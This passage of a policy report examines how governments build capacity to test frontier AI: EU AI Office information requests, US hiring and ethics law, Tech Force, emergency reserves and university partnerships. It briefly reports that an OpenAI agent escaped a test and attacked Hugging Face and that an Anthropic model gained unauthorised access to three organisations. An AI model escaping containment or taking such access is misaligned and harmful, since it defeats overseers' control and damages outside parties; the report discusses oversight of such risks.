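Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began. One set asked developers of some of the most advanced models about safety, security, outside evaluations and post-release monitoring. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the Office (Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*).

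Most of the companies that received a request had to answer questions about copyright and training data. Lawyers and policy staff can check from the replies whether a company has published what the Act requires, but judging the quality of a developer's external evaluation takes someone who could have designed one. The Office asked about these evaluations instead of doing its own. This is a sensible use of a small staff, but the usefulness of the answers will depend on the quality of the evaluations.

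Virkkunen said that some developers received no request because the Commission was already in close dialogue with them (Nemko Digital, *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests*, 2026). Voluntary cooperation still comes first, as it does in London, but the Commission can now make a formal request if it isn't satisfied.

In the summer of 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three organisations. Brando Benifei, one of the MEPs who steered the AI Act through Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post. In October Commissioner Henna Virkkunen confirmed that the AI Office had sent requests for information to both companies. The Office had found the documents they volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI,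 Anthropic* (2026), which summarised a Euronews report.

Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents, presumably because both happened while the companies were testing their models, and many of the Act's duties depend on a company offering a model in the EU. If the companies are right to resist on that ground, the Commission could lose access to models during testing, when the most dangerous behaviour has appeared so far. Testers that rely on voluntary access don't have this problem, because a developer can show them a model at any stage.

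### Access to Mythos

The UK institute published its results on Claude Mythos Preview soon after Anthropic announced the model in April 2026. In May several MEPs said that EU rules could not deal with the risks of such models (Agence Europe's *MEPs warn that EU rules are inadequate to deal with AI models*). Anthropic later offered ENISA, the EU's cyber security agency, access to the model. Virkkunen told Parliament that from August access would be mandatory where necessary.

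The British lead shows what a developer looks for when it chooses a tester, since the UK institute had a simulated company network ready and people who had run other models through it. It doesn't show that the law is useless, because the Commission had no power to compel access in April. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that in September the Commission was still building secure environments for its own tests and discussing them with Anthropic and OpenAI. The Commission would not say which models it meant to test. The accident at the UK institute in July is a good reason not to hurry this work.

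An order to hand over a model could also conflict with American law. The United States used export controls to block Mythos in mid-2026, and a developer that received conflicting orders from Brussels and Washington would probably obey its own government. President Trump already objects to European fines on technology companies, and he threatened that the EU would pay "a very big price" after the Commission fined Google €890 million in July under a different law. Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis* reported McNamara's warning that the administration might treat enforcement of the AI Act as an attack on American business.

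### The Commission's answer, and where to put 38 people

Virkkunen says the EU has adequate tools for AI systems that escape control. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that the Act's rules cover a model's whole life, that the 60 experts advise on enforcement, and that the Commission is guiding companies on how to evaluate their models and how long to allow for it. A Commission official told Soares that the Office wants a "constructive dialogue" with developers. A court ruling that the rules do cover a model's whole life would settle the dispute over the summer's incidents in the Commission's favour. None of this addresses the complaint about staff numbers, which the Commission has in effect accepted by asking for 38 more people.

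Virkkunen has also suggested that developers' warnings about human extinction may be marketing, and that a company that considers its system very dangerous should not release it (cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*). The second point is fair, but a regulator needs its own evidence to judge whether a warning is marketing.

With so few people, the Office has to decide which risks to leave for later. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit, wants it to concentrate on the few developers with the most capable models and perhaps start with cyber risks, without neglecting biological weapons and loss of control. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, warns against putting all the Office's resources into cyber security and loss of control just because those risks make headlines. Touzet's argument is stronger for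 model evaluations, which need the scarcest staff and which national authorities cannot take over. Lazaro Cabrera's point applies more to the compliance unit, whose lawyers can pursue other breaches without taking anyone away from testing.

Touzet expects the first three to six months of enforcement to set the tone for years. Enforcement starts in August 2026, so the six months end in early February 2027, when the Office will have had barely a month to hire anyone with the new budget.

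## Short-term appointments and staff exchanges with industry

A government that can't keep specialists may still be able to borrow them for a year or two. The UK institute's 24-month appointments and the European AI Office's one-year contracts already work roughly this way, as would the "tours of duty" that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, proposed for the US center in July 2026. Someone who joins for a year gives up less than someone who joins for a career, and arrives with current knowledge of how developers work. US law offers several ways to arrange this, but most are a poor fit for the people a testing body would most like to borrow, who often own shares in the companies it tests.

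### The legal routes

*Building AI Surge Capacity*, a report by the think tank Institute for Law & AI, compares the main ways to bring outside AI experts into government quickly. The table also includes loans between agencies and the Pentagon's staff exchange with companies.

| Route | Who can come | Who pays | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intergovernmental Personnel Act | Staff of universities, non-profits and federally funded research centres | The agency, the home organisation or both | Two years, extendable to four |
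| Expert or consultant | Anyone | The agency, up to about $163,000 a year in 2025, unless the person waives pay | No limit for occasional work, two years at most if more than half-time |
| Schedule A | Anyone, for most categories | The agency, on the ordinary federal scale | From 60 days a year to four years |
| Direct hire | Any qualified applicant | The agency, on the ordinary federal scale | Permanent or fixed-term |
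| Detail from another agency | Federal employees | Usually the borrowing agency | Usually months, renewable |
| Pentagon exchange | Company employees, and Pentagon staff going the other way | The home employer | Three months to two years, renewable to four |

Borrowing staff under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act can be the cheapest route, because a university or non-profit can keep paying its employee, and a charity can cover the cost. METR could lend the center an evaluator in this way. The act excludes for-profit companies, including public benefit corporations such as Anthropic. OpenAI has both non-profit and for-profit parts, so its eligibility is unclear. Agencies typically need three to six months to arrange an assignment, and the lender can end it at any time.

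An agency can appoint a consultant from anywhere, including a frontier developer. But consultants may not do work that the agency's regular employees do, or fill in for missing staff. The US center's regular employees test models, so this rule could bar consultants from much of the testing they would be brought in to do. Neither consultants nor people on loan under the act may supervise federal employees, although both may lead projects.

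Schedule A is a set of exceptions to competitive hiring. One allows 30-day appointments for critical needs, which can be extended once for another 30 days. Another allows appointments of up to four years for fellowships and exchanges with industry. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) can create new exceptions without Congress. The center can already use direct hire for several kinds of AI job. Direct hire leads to an ordinary federal post, so a recruit can leave after a year but doesn't have to.

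An agency can give the legal status of special government employee to people it appoints by these routes if it expects them to work no more than 130 days in any 365-day period. They can keep drawing a company salary, even for days on which the government pays them. The limit is about half a working year, so nobody on a full-time one-year tour qualifies. The status suits advisers and specialists on call for emergencies.

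Agencies can also lend staff to each other, which Americans call a detail, though this does not increase the government's total expertise. An Energy Department weapons scientist who already has a security clearance could join the center for a few months, but some agencies take weeks or months to accept another's clearance.

Under the Pentagon's exchange, the company keeps paying its employee, who is barred from seeing trade secrets or other private information of commercial value to that company. An engineer on loan from OpenAI therefore couldn't read Anthropic's confidential test results. The engineer could still teach Pentagon staff how to build software on a model, which is useful but does little to help them test models.

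### Why shares get in the way

A researcher at a frontier developer might take unpaid leave for a one-year post at the US center. Section 208 of the federal criminal code would forbid her to take a substantial part in any matter that would directly and predictably affect her own finances, her spouse's, or those of a company that employs her or is negotiating to hire her. She could not help test her own company's model. She might also be barred from testing rivals' models, because a damaging report on a rival could raise the value of her shares in her own company. An ethics official would have to decide whether that effect was direct enough to count. The center has agreements with five developers, and on the strictest reading of the law she could not test any of their models.

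Selling the shares would remove the problem, but she may be unable to sell shares in a private company. She would also miss any later growth in their value and would probably lose any shares that had not yet vested (become fully hers). Few people would sell early in a rise in value like Anthropic's since 2023 for a one-year post. The agency can sometimes waive the rule, but only case by case.

If an appointee keeps her company shares, section 209 is an obstacle because it forbids outside pay for government work and carries criminal penalties for both payer and recipient. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel reduced this obstacle on 3 March 2026. *Application of 18 U.S.C. § 209* (2026) considers a hypothetical employee of a large technology firm who received restricted stock units (promised shares that arrive in instalments) in December 2024. The units vest quarterly over three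 years, and the employee begins a 12-month government post in January 2026, so four of the 12 instalments would vest during the post. If the whole award were worth $900,000, the employee would receive $300,000 in company shares while earning a government salary.

The office concluded that this is generally lawful if the company awarded the shares for past work, treats other staff on leave the same way, and doesn't intend the shares as payment for government service. It also considered how much business the company does with the agency, and whether the employee could use the post to help the company. The office assumed that Company A was large, publicly traded and diversified, which is a poor fit for frontier developers. OpenAI and Anthropic were both private at the time, and the office left start-ups aside because their policies are less settled. The office also assumed that the employee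 would stay out of every matter affecting Company A, so the opinion deals with pay and leaves the restrictions of section 208 in place.

In most government technology work, staff on leave from a company can easily stay out of decisions that affect it. An engineer on leave from Nvidia who rebuilds a housing department's database will seldom handle a decision that affects Nvidia, but a model tester handles decisions that affect AI developers every day. The opinion therefore helps agencies that want software built much more than those that want developers examined.

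OPM, which asked for the opinion, argued that making recruits forfeit deferred pay would be unworkable because nearly everyone it would want from the private sector has some. Ethics specialists were sceptical. According to Nextgov/FCW's *DOJ clears the way for government to hire technologists* (2026), Cynthia Brown of the watchdog Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington questioned replacing existing government staff with people who might still be beholden to a company. *The Trump administration is blurring the public and private sector workforce* (Rogelberg, 2026) reported that OPM's director, Scott Kupor, would not rule out conflicts of interest.

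The researcher may return to her developer afterwards, but federal law permanently forbids her to represent it, or anyone else, before the government on a specific matter she worked on substantially as an official. For example, she could not argue the company's side in a dispute over an evaluation she had helped to run. Lawyers may read the rule more broadly. The Institute for Law & AI notes that the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's lawyers tell staff to expect to stay out of the same matter altogether when they return. If her developer did the same, she might be less useful to it on the work she knew best.

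### The US Tech Force

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) launched the US Tech Force in December 2025 to hire 1,000 technologists for two-year terms, possibly by the end of March. OPM tests and screens applicants, then sends agencies shared lists of candidates. Agencies choose their own recruits from these lists, then pay and manage them. OPM publishes the number of applicants who pass its screening but does not appear to have published the total number who apply.

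| Date | Progress |
|---|---|
| April 2026 | 717 candidates on three lists: 353 software engineers, 201 data scientists and a mixed group of 163 |
| May 2026 | 180 to 200 hired, 10 at work |
| June 2026 | About 60 at work |
| November 2026 | About 500 at work |

The November figure comes from FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers*. In April the Treasury's chief information officer posted that he had already recruited over 100 people from the programme, according to FedScoop's *OPM is floating hundreds of Tech Force candidates to agencies*. A month later only ten recruits had started work anywhere in the government.

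Agencies' personnel offices were not used to shared lists and were unsure which hiring rules applied, and background checks took time. Pete Waterman, director of the government's cloud security programme, wrote on LinkedIn in August that the preference for military veterans had made hiring difficult. He was put on temporary leave as a result of the post.

Five hundred recruits in under a year is still a good result by federal standards. The Biden administration's AI Talent Surge hired about 250 people in a year, and the U.S. Digital Corps, an earlier scheme for young technologists, took 70 in 2024. Institute for Law & AI's *US Tech Force* makes a further comparison with the Presidential Management Fellows programme, in which OPM also vetted candidates for agencies to choose from. In the ten years before that programme closed in 2025, on average half of its finalists found no federal post.

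Tech Force's placement rate is hard to calculate. Its 500 recruits equal 70% of the candidates on April's lists. But by June OPM had 1,829 qualified technology candidates, including people from a cyber security scholarship scheme (Kupor, 2026, *Current OPM Cross-Government Hiring Actions*), and the recruits equal only 27% of that total. No Tech Force recruit can complete a two-year stint before spring 2028. The U.S. Digital Corps has had fellows finish, and its *Celebrating Largest Ever Digital Corps Graduating Cohort* describes some who moved patient safety data out of contractors' systems and into the government's.

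Tech Force offers recruits between $150,000 and $200,000, while the Digital Corps started its fellows in Washington at $86,000. Tech Force recruits enter at GS-14, one of the highest grades on the ordinary federal scale, although one person familiar with the programme told Nextgov/FCW (*Tech Force set out to hire 1,000 technologists last year*, 2026) that they lack the usual experience for that grade. The higher pay should help recruitment, but it may annoy experienced colleagues on the same grade.

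Tech Force recruits mostly build things, with projects that cover putting AI into use, writing applications, modernising data and delivering digital services. The Institute for Law & AI suggests adding AI model evaluation, partly because national security work of that kind would attract strong candidates. The programme may give agencies engineers who can spot a bad product, but it was not designed to produce people who can judge a frontier model. The same is true of OPM's *War Force to Recruit Top Engineers to Enhance American Military Technological Dominance*, a 2026 campaign to hire engineers who will put frontier AI and other software into military units.

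Frontier developers take part in Tech Force, which had 37 partner companies by June 2026, including OpenAI, Google Public Sector, Meta and xAI, according to MeriTalk's *OPM Expands Tech Force With 9 New Industry Partners*. Anthropic was not on the list. The partners offer training, nominate staff for government service and help recruits find jobs afterwards. They also lend managers, who take unpaid leave and keep their unvested shares. In May, according to FedScoop's *Tech Force director says roughly 200 have been hired through the program*, OPM had more than 15 candidates for these posts, but only three or four were going through the formalities of joining.

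### Four lieutenant colonels

In June 2025 the US Army commissioned four technology executives as lieutenant colonels in a new reserve unit, Detachment 201. They were Shyam Sankar and Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officers of Palantir and Meta; Kevin Weil, OpenAI's chief product officer; and Bob McGrew, a former head of research at OpenAI who was advising Thinking Machines Lab, an AI start-up. The Army commissioned them directly, without an open competition, so there is no applicant pool to compare with Tech Force's.

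The Army expected each of the four executives serving as officers to work about 120 hours a year. Their combined 480 hours are less than a quarter of one full-time job. In that time they can tell generals which technologies are worth trying, but they cannot test a model or read through a contractor's results.

US law generally treats reserve officers on training duty as special government employees, so the four could keep their company salaries and shares. Section 208 still bars them from working on matters affecting their companies, and Palantir, Meta and OpenAI all seek military business. A month after Weil's commissioning, the Pentagon announced its agreements with four developers, including OpenAI. The awards came from a different office, and the law would have kept Weil out of them. But outsiders can't check how well such a separation works, and the restrictions most limit the advice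 about AI suppliers that the Army most needs from these officers.

### Who is left to supervise

The government is recruiting newcomers after losing a large part of its technical staff. FedScoop reported in May 2026, using OPM data, that the government had lost more than 16,500 people in IT posts since President Trump took office in January 2025. Nextgov/FCW puts the loss of technology employees at almost 20,000, probably because the two counts define the work differently. By November, Tech Force had replaced about one in 33 of the people lost, based on the lower figure. The administration also closed 18F, a GSA team that built software for other agencies, and turned the U.S. Digital Service into the U.S. DOGE Service. Nextgov/FCW reported in May that the Digital Corps had taken no new class since the change of administration.

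Agencies normally give laid-off federal employees priority for vacancies they are qualified for, but the hiring authority behind Tech Force doesn't require this. Some of the people who left knew how their agency's systems worked, which contractor had built them and what had gone wrong before. Even a good engineer hired straight from university would not know these things.

Kupor told Nextgov/FCW that many recruits would work in self-contained Tech Force teams, though some would join existing units. The Tech Force teams report to the head of the agency, and the Institute for Law & AI warns that they could become insular. Where an agency has lost its experienced staff, a self-contained team may be the only practical arrangement. The programme plans to draw most of its managers from partner companies, so a team's manager may well be on leave from one. A young engineer who found a fault in that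 company's product would have to report it to a manager who holds shares in the company and must stay out of the matter.

The loss of experienced staff also weakens the other ways of bringing in outside experts. People on loan from universities and non-profits cannot supervise federal employees, and neither can consultants. Official guidance requires an agency that hires contractors for sensitive work to have enough in-house expertise to judge what they produce. All these outside experts therefore depend on permanent staff who can direct their work, check it, and continue it afterwards.

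### Hiring in an emergency

The Institute for Law & AI considers crises in which the US government would need outside experts within days, such as the theft of a model's weights or an AI agent spreading across networks. Even the faster hiring routes routinely take three to six months. A Secret clearance takes several months, and a Top Secret clearance with access to the most sensitive intelligence often takes a year or more. Clearances also generally require citizenship, and non-citizens earned 59% of the AI doctorates that American universities awarded in 2022.

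The institute's main proposal is a National AI Reserve Corps. A government office would recruit specialists from companies, universities and non-profits, clear them in advance and train them with the relevant agencies, perhaps twice a year. Reservists would keep their normal jobs until called, then serve as special government employees for up to 130 days a year. The institute considers placing the corps in the White House, the Energy Department, the Department of Homeland Security or NIST. Several researchers at frontier developers told the institute they would be less likely to join a Homeland Security programme.

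Its other proposals are smaller:

1. Agencies would list the AI security experts they already employ, with their clearances.
2. They would write crisis clauses into contracts and keep some experts on retainer, paid only for the hours they work.
3. OPM or Congress would create a hiring authority for AI emergencies, or Congress would open the Intergovernmental Personnel Act to companies.
4. Agencies would make more use of interim clearances and agree on how to treat past drug use.
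5. Agencies would train or recruit hiring staff who can recognise AI talent.

The first of these costs little and would help whatever else happens. The reserve corps would solve the problem of delay, since agencies would hire and vet reservists before a crisis. It would do less about conflicts of interest, because section 208 also applies to special government employees. When an OpenAI agent attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, many of the people who knew the model best worked for OpenAI. As reservists, they would have needed a waiver to join a government investigation of it. The institute suggests waivers and information barriers, both of which agencies would have to prepare in advance.

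Employers could also weaken such a reserve. The institute acknowledges that a developer caught up in a crisis would want to keep its best staff at the company. The developer would also have a commercial reason to send someone who could shape the official account. A reserve drawn heavily from non-profits, national laboratories and universities would avoid most of these problems, but its members would know less about the newest models.

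### What a tour of duty is good for

Experts on loan are most valuable in areas where knowledge goes out of date quickly, such as breaking safeguards or drawing out a new model's abilities. A researcher who spent last year doing this work inside a developer may notice things within a week that a permanent official would miss. But these researchers usually hold shares in the developer, so the center will find it easiest to borrow them from non-profits or after they have sold their shares.

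Speed is a weaker argument for short-term appointments than it looks. Even with White House backing and a simplified hiring process, Tech Force took 11 months to reach half its target. A recruit who waits six months or more for a clearance could spend most of a one-year tour unable to read classified results. Two years would be a sensible minimum for people who test models for national security risks, unless they already have a clearance.

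Governments also lose knowledge when short appointments end, as the UK institute does when someone who wrote a test leaves. American agencies are badly placed to limit this loss, since those GAO reviewed had no policies requiring staff to record what they learned from buying AI.

Hopes of a future job can threaten a recruit's loyalty as much as ties to a former employer. Tech Force's partners have agreed to consider its alumni for jobs, and a recruit who hopes to join one has a reason not to embarrass it. Section 208 applies only once the recruit and the company start negotiating. Research on other regulators is mixed on how much such hopes change officials' behaviour. Officials may also assume disloyalty where there is none, which may be why the center lost Collin Burns within days of choosing him as director.

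Staff exchanges also depend on the companies' goodwill, because partners decide whom to nominate and developers have little reason to part with their best evaluators. The center has other ways to find people. In December 2025, when it was called CAISI, it invited outsiders to apply for federal jobs, come as guest researchers or collaborate through non-profits. It also has an office in San Francisco for people who don't want to move to Washington. Candidates who apply on their own are a better basis for a testing body than those their employers have picked.

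The Institute for Law & AI suggests two ways to get more lasting value from Tech Force. The president could give recruits who finish their term up to three years to move into permanent federal jobs without competing again, as former Peace Corps volunteers can for a shorter time. Partner companies could also take existing officials for a year or two. The center might gain more from sending a permanent tester to a developer than from borrowing one, because the tester would learn how the company runs its own evaluations, return to a job at the center, and have no shares to sell.

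## Partnerships with universities

A researcher who tests AI for the government under a university contract keeps her academic job and doesn't become an official, so the agency doesn't have to find her a post, match a developer's pay or ask her to sell shares. The agency also gets things that one recruit can't bring, including course material, time to develop new test methods, and students who may later work for the government. But officials still have to judge the researchers' work and put it to use. The Pentagon's work with Virginia Tech shows that a university can produce a lot for a small testing office, but that the office can easily lose the means to use it.

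### The Pentagon's center at Stevens

Stevens Institute of Technology (2020), a university in New Jersey, announced in November 2020 that the Pentagon had chosen it to lead a new Acquisition Innovation Research Center (AIRC). Stevens already ran a university-affiliated research center, a type of institution that the Pentagon funds for years at a time and can give work to without a competition. Stevens passes much of the work to other universities. Laura Freeman of Virginia Tech, one of the center's leaders, said in Virginia Tech (2021) that its purpose was to help the government buy the next radar efficiently rather than design it.

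In September 2022 a team led by Freeman and her colleague Geoffrey Kerr began work for the Pentagon's operational testing office, which wanted better ways to test systems that use AI or keep changing after delivery. *Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation* (Freeman, Kerr and colleagues, 2023) describes the team's first-year work on how to evaluate AI when testers have little or no understanding of its algorithms. The second-year report, *Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation for AI/ML, Autonomous, and Evolving Systems* (Freeman and Kerr, 2024), names 59 contributors from seven research organisations, 18 of them students. They included statisticians, engineers and software developers, and few of them probably worked on the project full-time. The testing office had fewer than 100 staff and could not have hired such a range of people for two years.

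One result was CODEX, a software tool that checks whether test data covers the conditions a system will meet. It calculates the share of possible pairs, or larger groups, of feature values that a data set contains. Suppose testers describe each photograph by five features, such as the weather and the time of day, each with four possible values. There are 1,024 full combinations but only 160 pairs of values from different features. Each photograph contains ten pairs, so 16 well-chosen photographs can cover all 160. CODEX can also list the combinations that appear in the test data but not in the training data. The team found that models performed less consistently on images with combinations missing from their training data.

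An agency could use the first calculation when buying almost any AI product, for example to check that its sample of past benefit claims includes every pairing of claim type and region. The second calculation requires the training data, which frontier developers keep secret. The team listed applying the method to large language models as future work.

Researchers at Purdue University designed a method to reduce the resources needed for testing. It starts with crude simulations, which use fewer resources than realistic ones, and chooses each new test by weighing the resources required against how much the test should reduce uncertainty about whether the system meets its requirements. The researchers tried the method on the vision system of a simulated self-driving car and measured how much testing was needed to bring the uncertainty below a set threshold.

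| How the testers chose tests | Tests needed | Computing cost (relative units) |
|---|---|---|
| The Purdue method | 17 | 1.61 |
| Most realistic simulation only | 10 | 4.34 |
| At random | 12 | 3.07 |

The method needed more tests but cost 63% less than using the most realistic simulation alone. This was one demonstration, and Freeman and Kerr recommended trying it next on a realistic purchase. A similar approach might suit the UK institute's cyber ranges, where long attempts are expensive, but only if results on cheap tasks predict results on hard ones.

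### Whether officials used the work

Freeman and Kerr count 71 publications and products from the second year, a generous count that includes briefings to the sponsor, attendance at conferences and a student's master's thesis defence. The team's influence on policy is more impressive. It reviewed and edited six of the testing office's policy documents. In April 2024 Freeman helped the office deal with the Pentagon AI office's comments on a draft manual, probably the manual on testing AI-enabled systems that the Department of Defense issued that December. Freeman and Kerr write that the office incorporated many of their recommendations into forthcoming guidance. This is the team's own account, but the editing makes it plausible.

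Adopting the tools was harder, and Freeman and Kerr acknowledge that turning the papers into something testers could use would take more effort, including training material and worked examples. The team gave CODEX and its tutorials to testers at a workshop in September 2024, at the end of the second year. Eight months later, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth halved the testing office and ordered an end to all its contractor support by 3 June 2025, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*. The order would have stopped any follow-on university work the office was then funding.

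GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) reports that the office that would have used the methods had 89 authorised civilian posts in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 by January 2026. Its cyber assessment programme, which had paid for much of CODEX, went from ten posts to five and then back to nine. The number of weapons and other programmes the office oversaw fell from 265 to 173. GAO found that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. An office this short of staff and expertise is unlikely to adopt an unfamiliar method, even if it is free.

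The price of the Virginia Tech task is hard to separate from the rest of the Stevens contracts, so the best available guide is AIRC's core research budget. According to HigherGov (2026), which compiles federal contract records, the Pentagon agreed to pay Stevens up to $6.1 million for the year from April 2026, for work that HigherGov estimates will occupy about 29 full-time staff. That is roughly $210,000 per person, compared with the $350,000 that the Institute for Progress allows for each technical employee at the US center. The comparison is rough, partly because the Stevens work includes general research on procurement and can be done by less specialised staff.

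Stevens won these contracts without competition. The ceiling on the contract that paid for the Virginia Tech task rose from $60 million to about $111 million. Its successor runs to 2029 and has a ceiling of $520 million, of which the Pentagon had committed $69 million by September 2025, according to HigherGov. The tasks include advising the Pentagon on the performance and risks of frontier AI. A standing contract lets officials start work quickly, but they seldom find out whether another university would have done the job better.

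The Acquisition Innovation Research Center (AIRC) holds small competitions among universities. In 2024 it invited short proposals by 15 October for projects that had to finish by 14 February 2025. It offered up to $250,000 to universities in its partnership and up to $10,000 to others, according to its *AIRC Innovation Projects*. The four-month limit is useful because AI models change quickly, but $10,000 would barely pay for a student's time.

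### Courses and graduates

Universities also help to train existing officials, and a Stevens team carried out the 2023 comparison of defence buyers' AI skills with existing courses. *DAU Credential Development and Workforce Development in Artificial Intelligence and Data Analytics* (Bayrak, 2023) describes how the team matched 587 skills and tasks from the Pentagon's own job descriptions against 18,239 online courses. A language model scored the similarity of each pair of descriptions, and the researchers refined the results by hand. The role of AI tester had 75 skills and tasks, the most of the 11 roles. A sample programme for managers leading AI projects took about 21 hours. It included a course on the world's smartest home, which suggests that matching descriptions is a poor way to find the training a manager needs. Bayrak also reports, from discussions with 13 specialists, that few people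 had time set aside for training in AI and data and that most did it in their own time, so few might have taken a longer programme.

The Pentagon has spent more on finding new staff. Congress required it to set up the Defense Civilian Training Corps, which prepares university students for civilian defence jobs. Stevens received $32.4 million to design and pilot the programme, nearly 30% of the Pentagon's commitments under the older contract (HigherGov). In August 2025 the Pentagon awarded up to $24.5 million more over two years (HigherGov (2025)). The programme covers procurement, finance, engineering and digital technology, so only some graduates will know much about AI. Graduates could become the informed buyers that GAO found missing, but few would be ready to design evaluations of frontier models.

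### The Air Force at MIT

In 2019 the Air Force founded an AI Accelerator with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and planned to spend about $15 million a year on it. Service members joined the project teams in Cambridge, where they could explain what a pilot or a maintenance crew needed and learn how the researchers worked. After returning to the military, an officer can apply a method without waiting for someone to turn a paper into a course, an advantage that the Virginia Tech project lacked. However, the arrangement takes officers away from other duties, and the military can then post them to jobs that have nothing to do with AI.

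The accelerator also produced an *Artificial Intelligence Acquisition Guidebook* in February 2022 for people who manage purchases. A guide written by researchers and officers together is more likely to fit the rules buyers work under than one written by academics alone. The guidebook came out nine months before ChatGPT, when a military buyer was more likely to commission a model trained on the service's own data than to rent access to a general-purpose one. Its readers therefore need newer advice on models whose training data they can't inspect.

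### Britain pays for research it does not direct

Britain uses universities to study how hostile states could use AI or attack AI systems, because these subjects are too large for the UK institute's own staff. The Laboratory for AI Security Research, which the government announced in November 2024 with £8.2 million of initial funding, brings GCHQ and other government bodies together with the University of Oxford, Queen's University Belfast and the Alan Turing Institute for this work. The intelligence agencies know which threats matter, and the academics can work on the parts of the problem that aren't secret.

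The UK institute leads the Alignment Project, which funds research on making models behave as their developers intend. In February 2026 the government announced 60 projects and £27 million of funding. If all the money went to those projects, the average grant would be £450,000, which would pay for one researcher on the institute's top advertised salary for less than three years, including pension. The grants get the institute the attention of many specialists who would never move to London or join the civil service, but it can't require them to put their own work aside and test a new model at short notice.

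The project's funders include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business. Their money pays for more projects, and alignment research helps everyone who builds or uses models. The arrangement would be harder to defend if the same companies were paying for evaluations of their own products. An academic who hopes for another grant may choose a question that suits the funder, and even a careful review of the results will not reveal which questions were avoided.

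### Institutes inside universities and research bodies

Singapore placed its whole AI safety institute in a university by giving the role to the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University in 2024. The government had set up the centre two years earlier with S$50 million, so it did not need to recruit a new team, and the institute's staff can hold academic posts. Canada's institute, launched in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years, has a small office in government and relies on the research organisation CIFAR and the National Research Council for much of the science.

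Canada's budget comes to C$10 million a year, less than a tenth of the UK institute's. For countries of this size, working through researchers who already have jobs is probably the only way to cover the subject, but it gives governments less control over the work. University groups choose people for their research and judge them by their publications, while the repeated testing that each new model needs is seldom publishable. Neither country can easily compel developers to provide early access, so their position is weaker than Britain's even where their scientists are equally good.

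### Secrets, computing and jobs in industry

Like officials, academics struggle to see inside closed models, and they usually have less bargaining power. They can examine models with downloadable weights, but the findings may not hold for the newest closed ones. Large experiments are also expensive. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* estimates that a body evaluating existing models, without training its own, would need millions of dollars of computing a year. Few university grants are that large.

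Secrecy also makes partnerships difficult, because academics need to publish and evaluators often work with material they can't disclose. In part of the AIRC project, researchers avoided this conflict by simulating a hypersonic missile from published sources, without classified or proprietary data. But they could check the simulation only against the paper it was based on, since flight test data was not available. Anyone can use the method, but the Pentagon would still have to find out whether it works on a real missile. Similarly, a university could publish a way of measuring how much an AI model helps someone plan an attack, while officials with clearances write the dangerous questions. Academics who work with the UK institute must also accept that some of their best results may stay unpublished.

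Universities also lose people to the developers. The Federation of American Scientists, a science policy think tank, reports that new PhDs who join AI companies often receive twice the maximum pay of most federal employees, and senior researchers five times as much or more. Some doctoral students trained with public money will therefore go on to work for the developers. A graduate who spent four years looking for flaws in models may keep doing so at a company, so the money isn't wasted, but the government can't count that graduate as part of its own capacity.

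### A laboratory outside the pay scale

The Federation of American Scientists proposes a National AI Laboratory for the Commerce Department, set up as a federally funded research and development center. The government pays for such a center over many years, but a university or non-profit runs it and hires its staff outside the federal pay scale. The California Institute of Technology runs NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory this way. The new laboratory would develop evaluations, test American and foreign models, and advise on export controls. Its staff could publish, which the federation thinks would attract researchers who are tired of companies' restrictions.

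The federation describes a prototype with dozens of researchers and support staff, which would cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. For the full version, it points to the Software Engineering Institute, a defence research center with about 700 staff and a budget of $130 million a year.

Those budgets would not cover the salaries that AI developers pay. If the federal pay ceiling the federation refers to is $195,200, the top of the ordinary scale, a senior researcher in industry earns about $976,000. Thirty of them would cost $29 million a year, roughly the whole prototype budget. The Software Engineering Institute spends about $186,000 per employee in total. The laboratory could pay a few people well above the federal limit, but it would have to rely on the appeal of the work to recruit most of its staff.

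To set up the laboratory, Commerce would have to publish at least three notices over 90 days, show that no existing source could meet the need, choose an operator and get the plan past the White House budget office. The last center that Commerce founded, for cyber security, took 17 months from first notice to contract. If the department began in January 2027, the laboratory would probably open in mid-2028, after developers had released several more generations of models.

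The law also requires the sponsor to have enough expertise to judge the center's work. The federation would make the US center the sponsor, which has perhaps 30 to 45 people and no permanent director. A laboratory of several hundred people could end up deciding how its supervisor judged it. The federation acknowledges related problems at existing centers, including missions that expand beyond their original purpose and agencies that renew contracts without fully considering alternatives. It also notes that the Energy Department tightened its oversight after complaints about poor management, then faced complaints of micromanagement.

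The strongest objection comes from the experience of the Pentagon's operational testing office. For years it relied on the Institute for Defense Analyses, which runs a federally funded center, for analysts and for the database of its test results. When Hegseth ended contractor support, the institute decided to cut staff, as it confirmed to CBS News. GAO has since asked whether the Pentagon needs its own store of test data. A sponsor can end a research contract far more quickly than Congress can abolish an agency, and the government may then lose any records and skills that belong to the contractor.

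The proposal therefore makes most sense as an addition to a larger US center. A center with enough permanent staff could set the laboratory's questions, keep copies of its tests and check its findings. It could also borrow the laboratory's researchers under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act. Congress would do better to fund the US center's own staff first, because they can start testing sooner and the center can't supervise the laboratory without them.

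## Private auditors and evaluation companies

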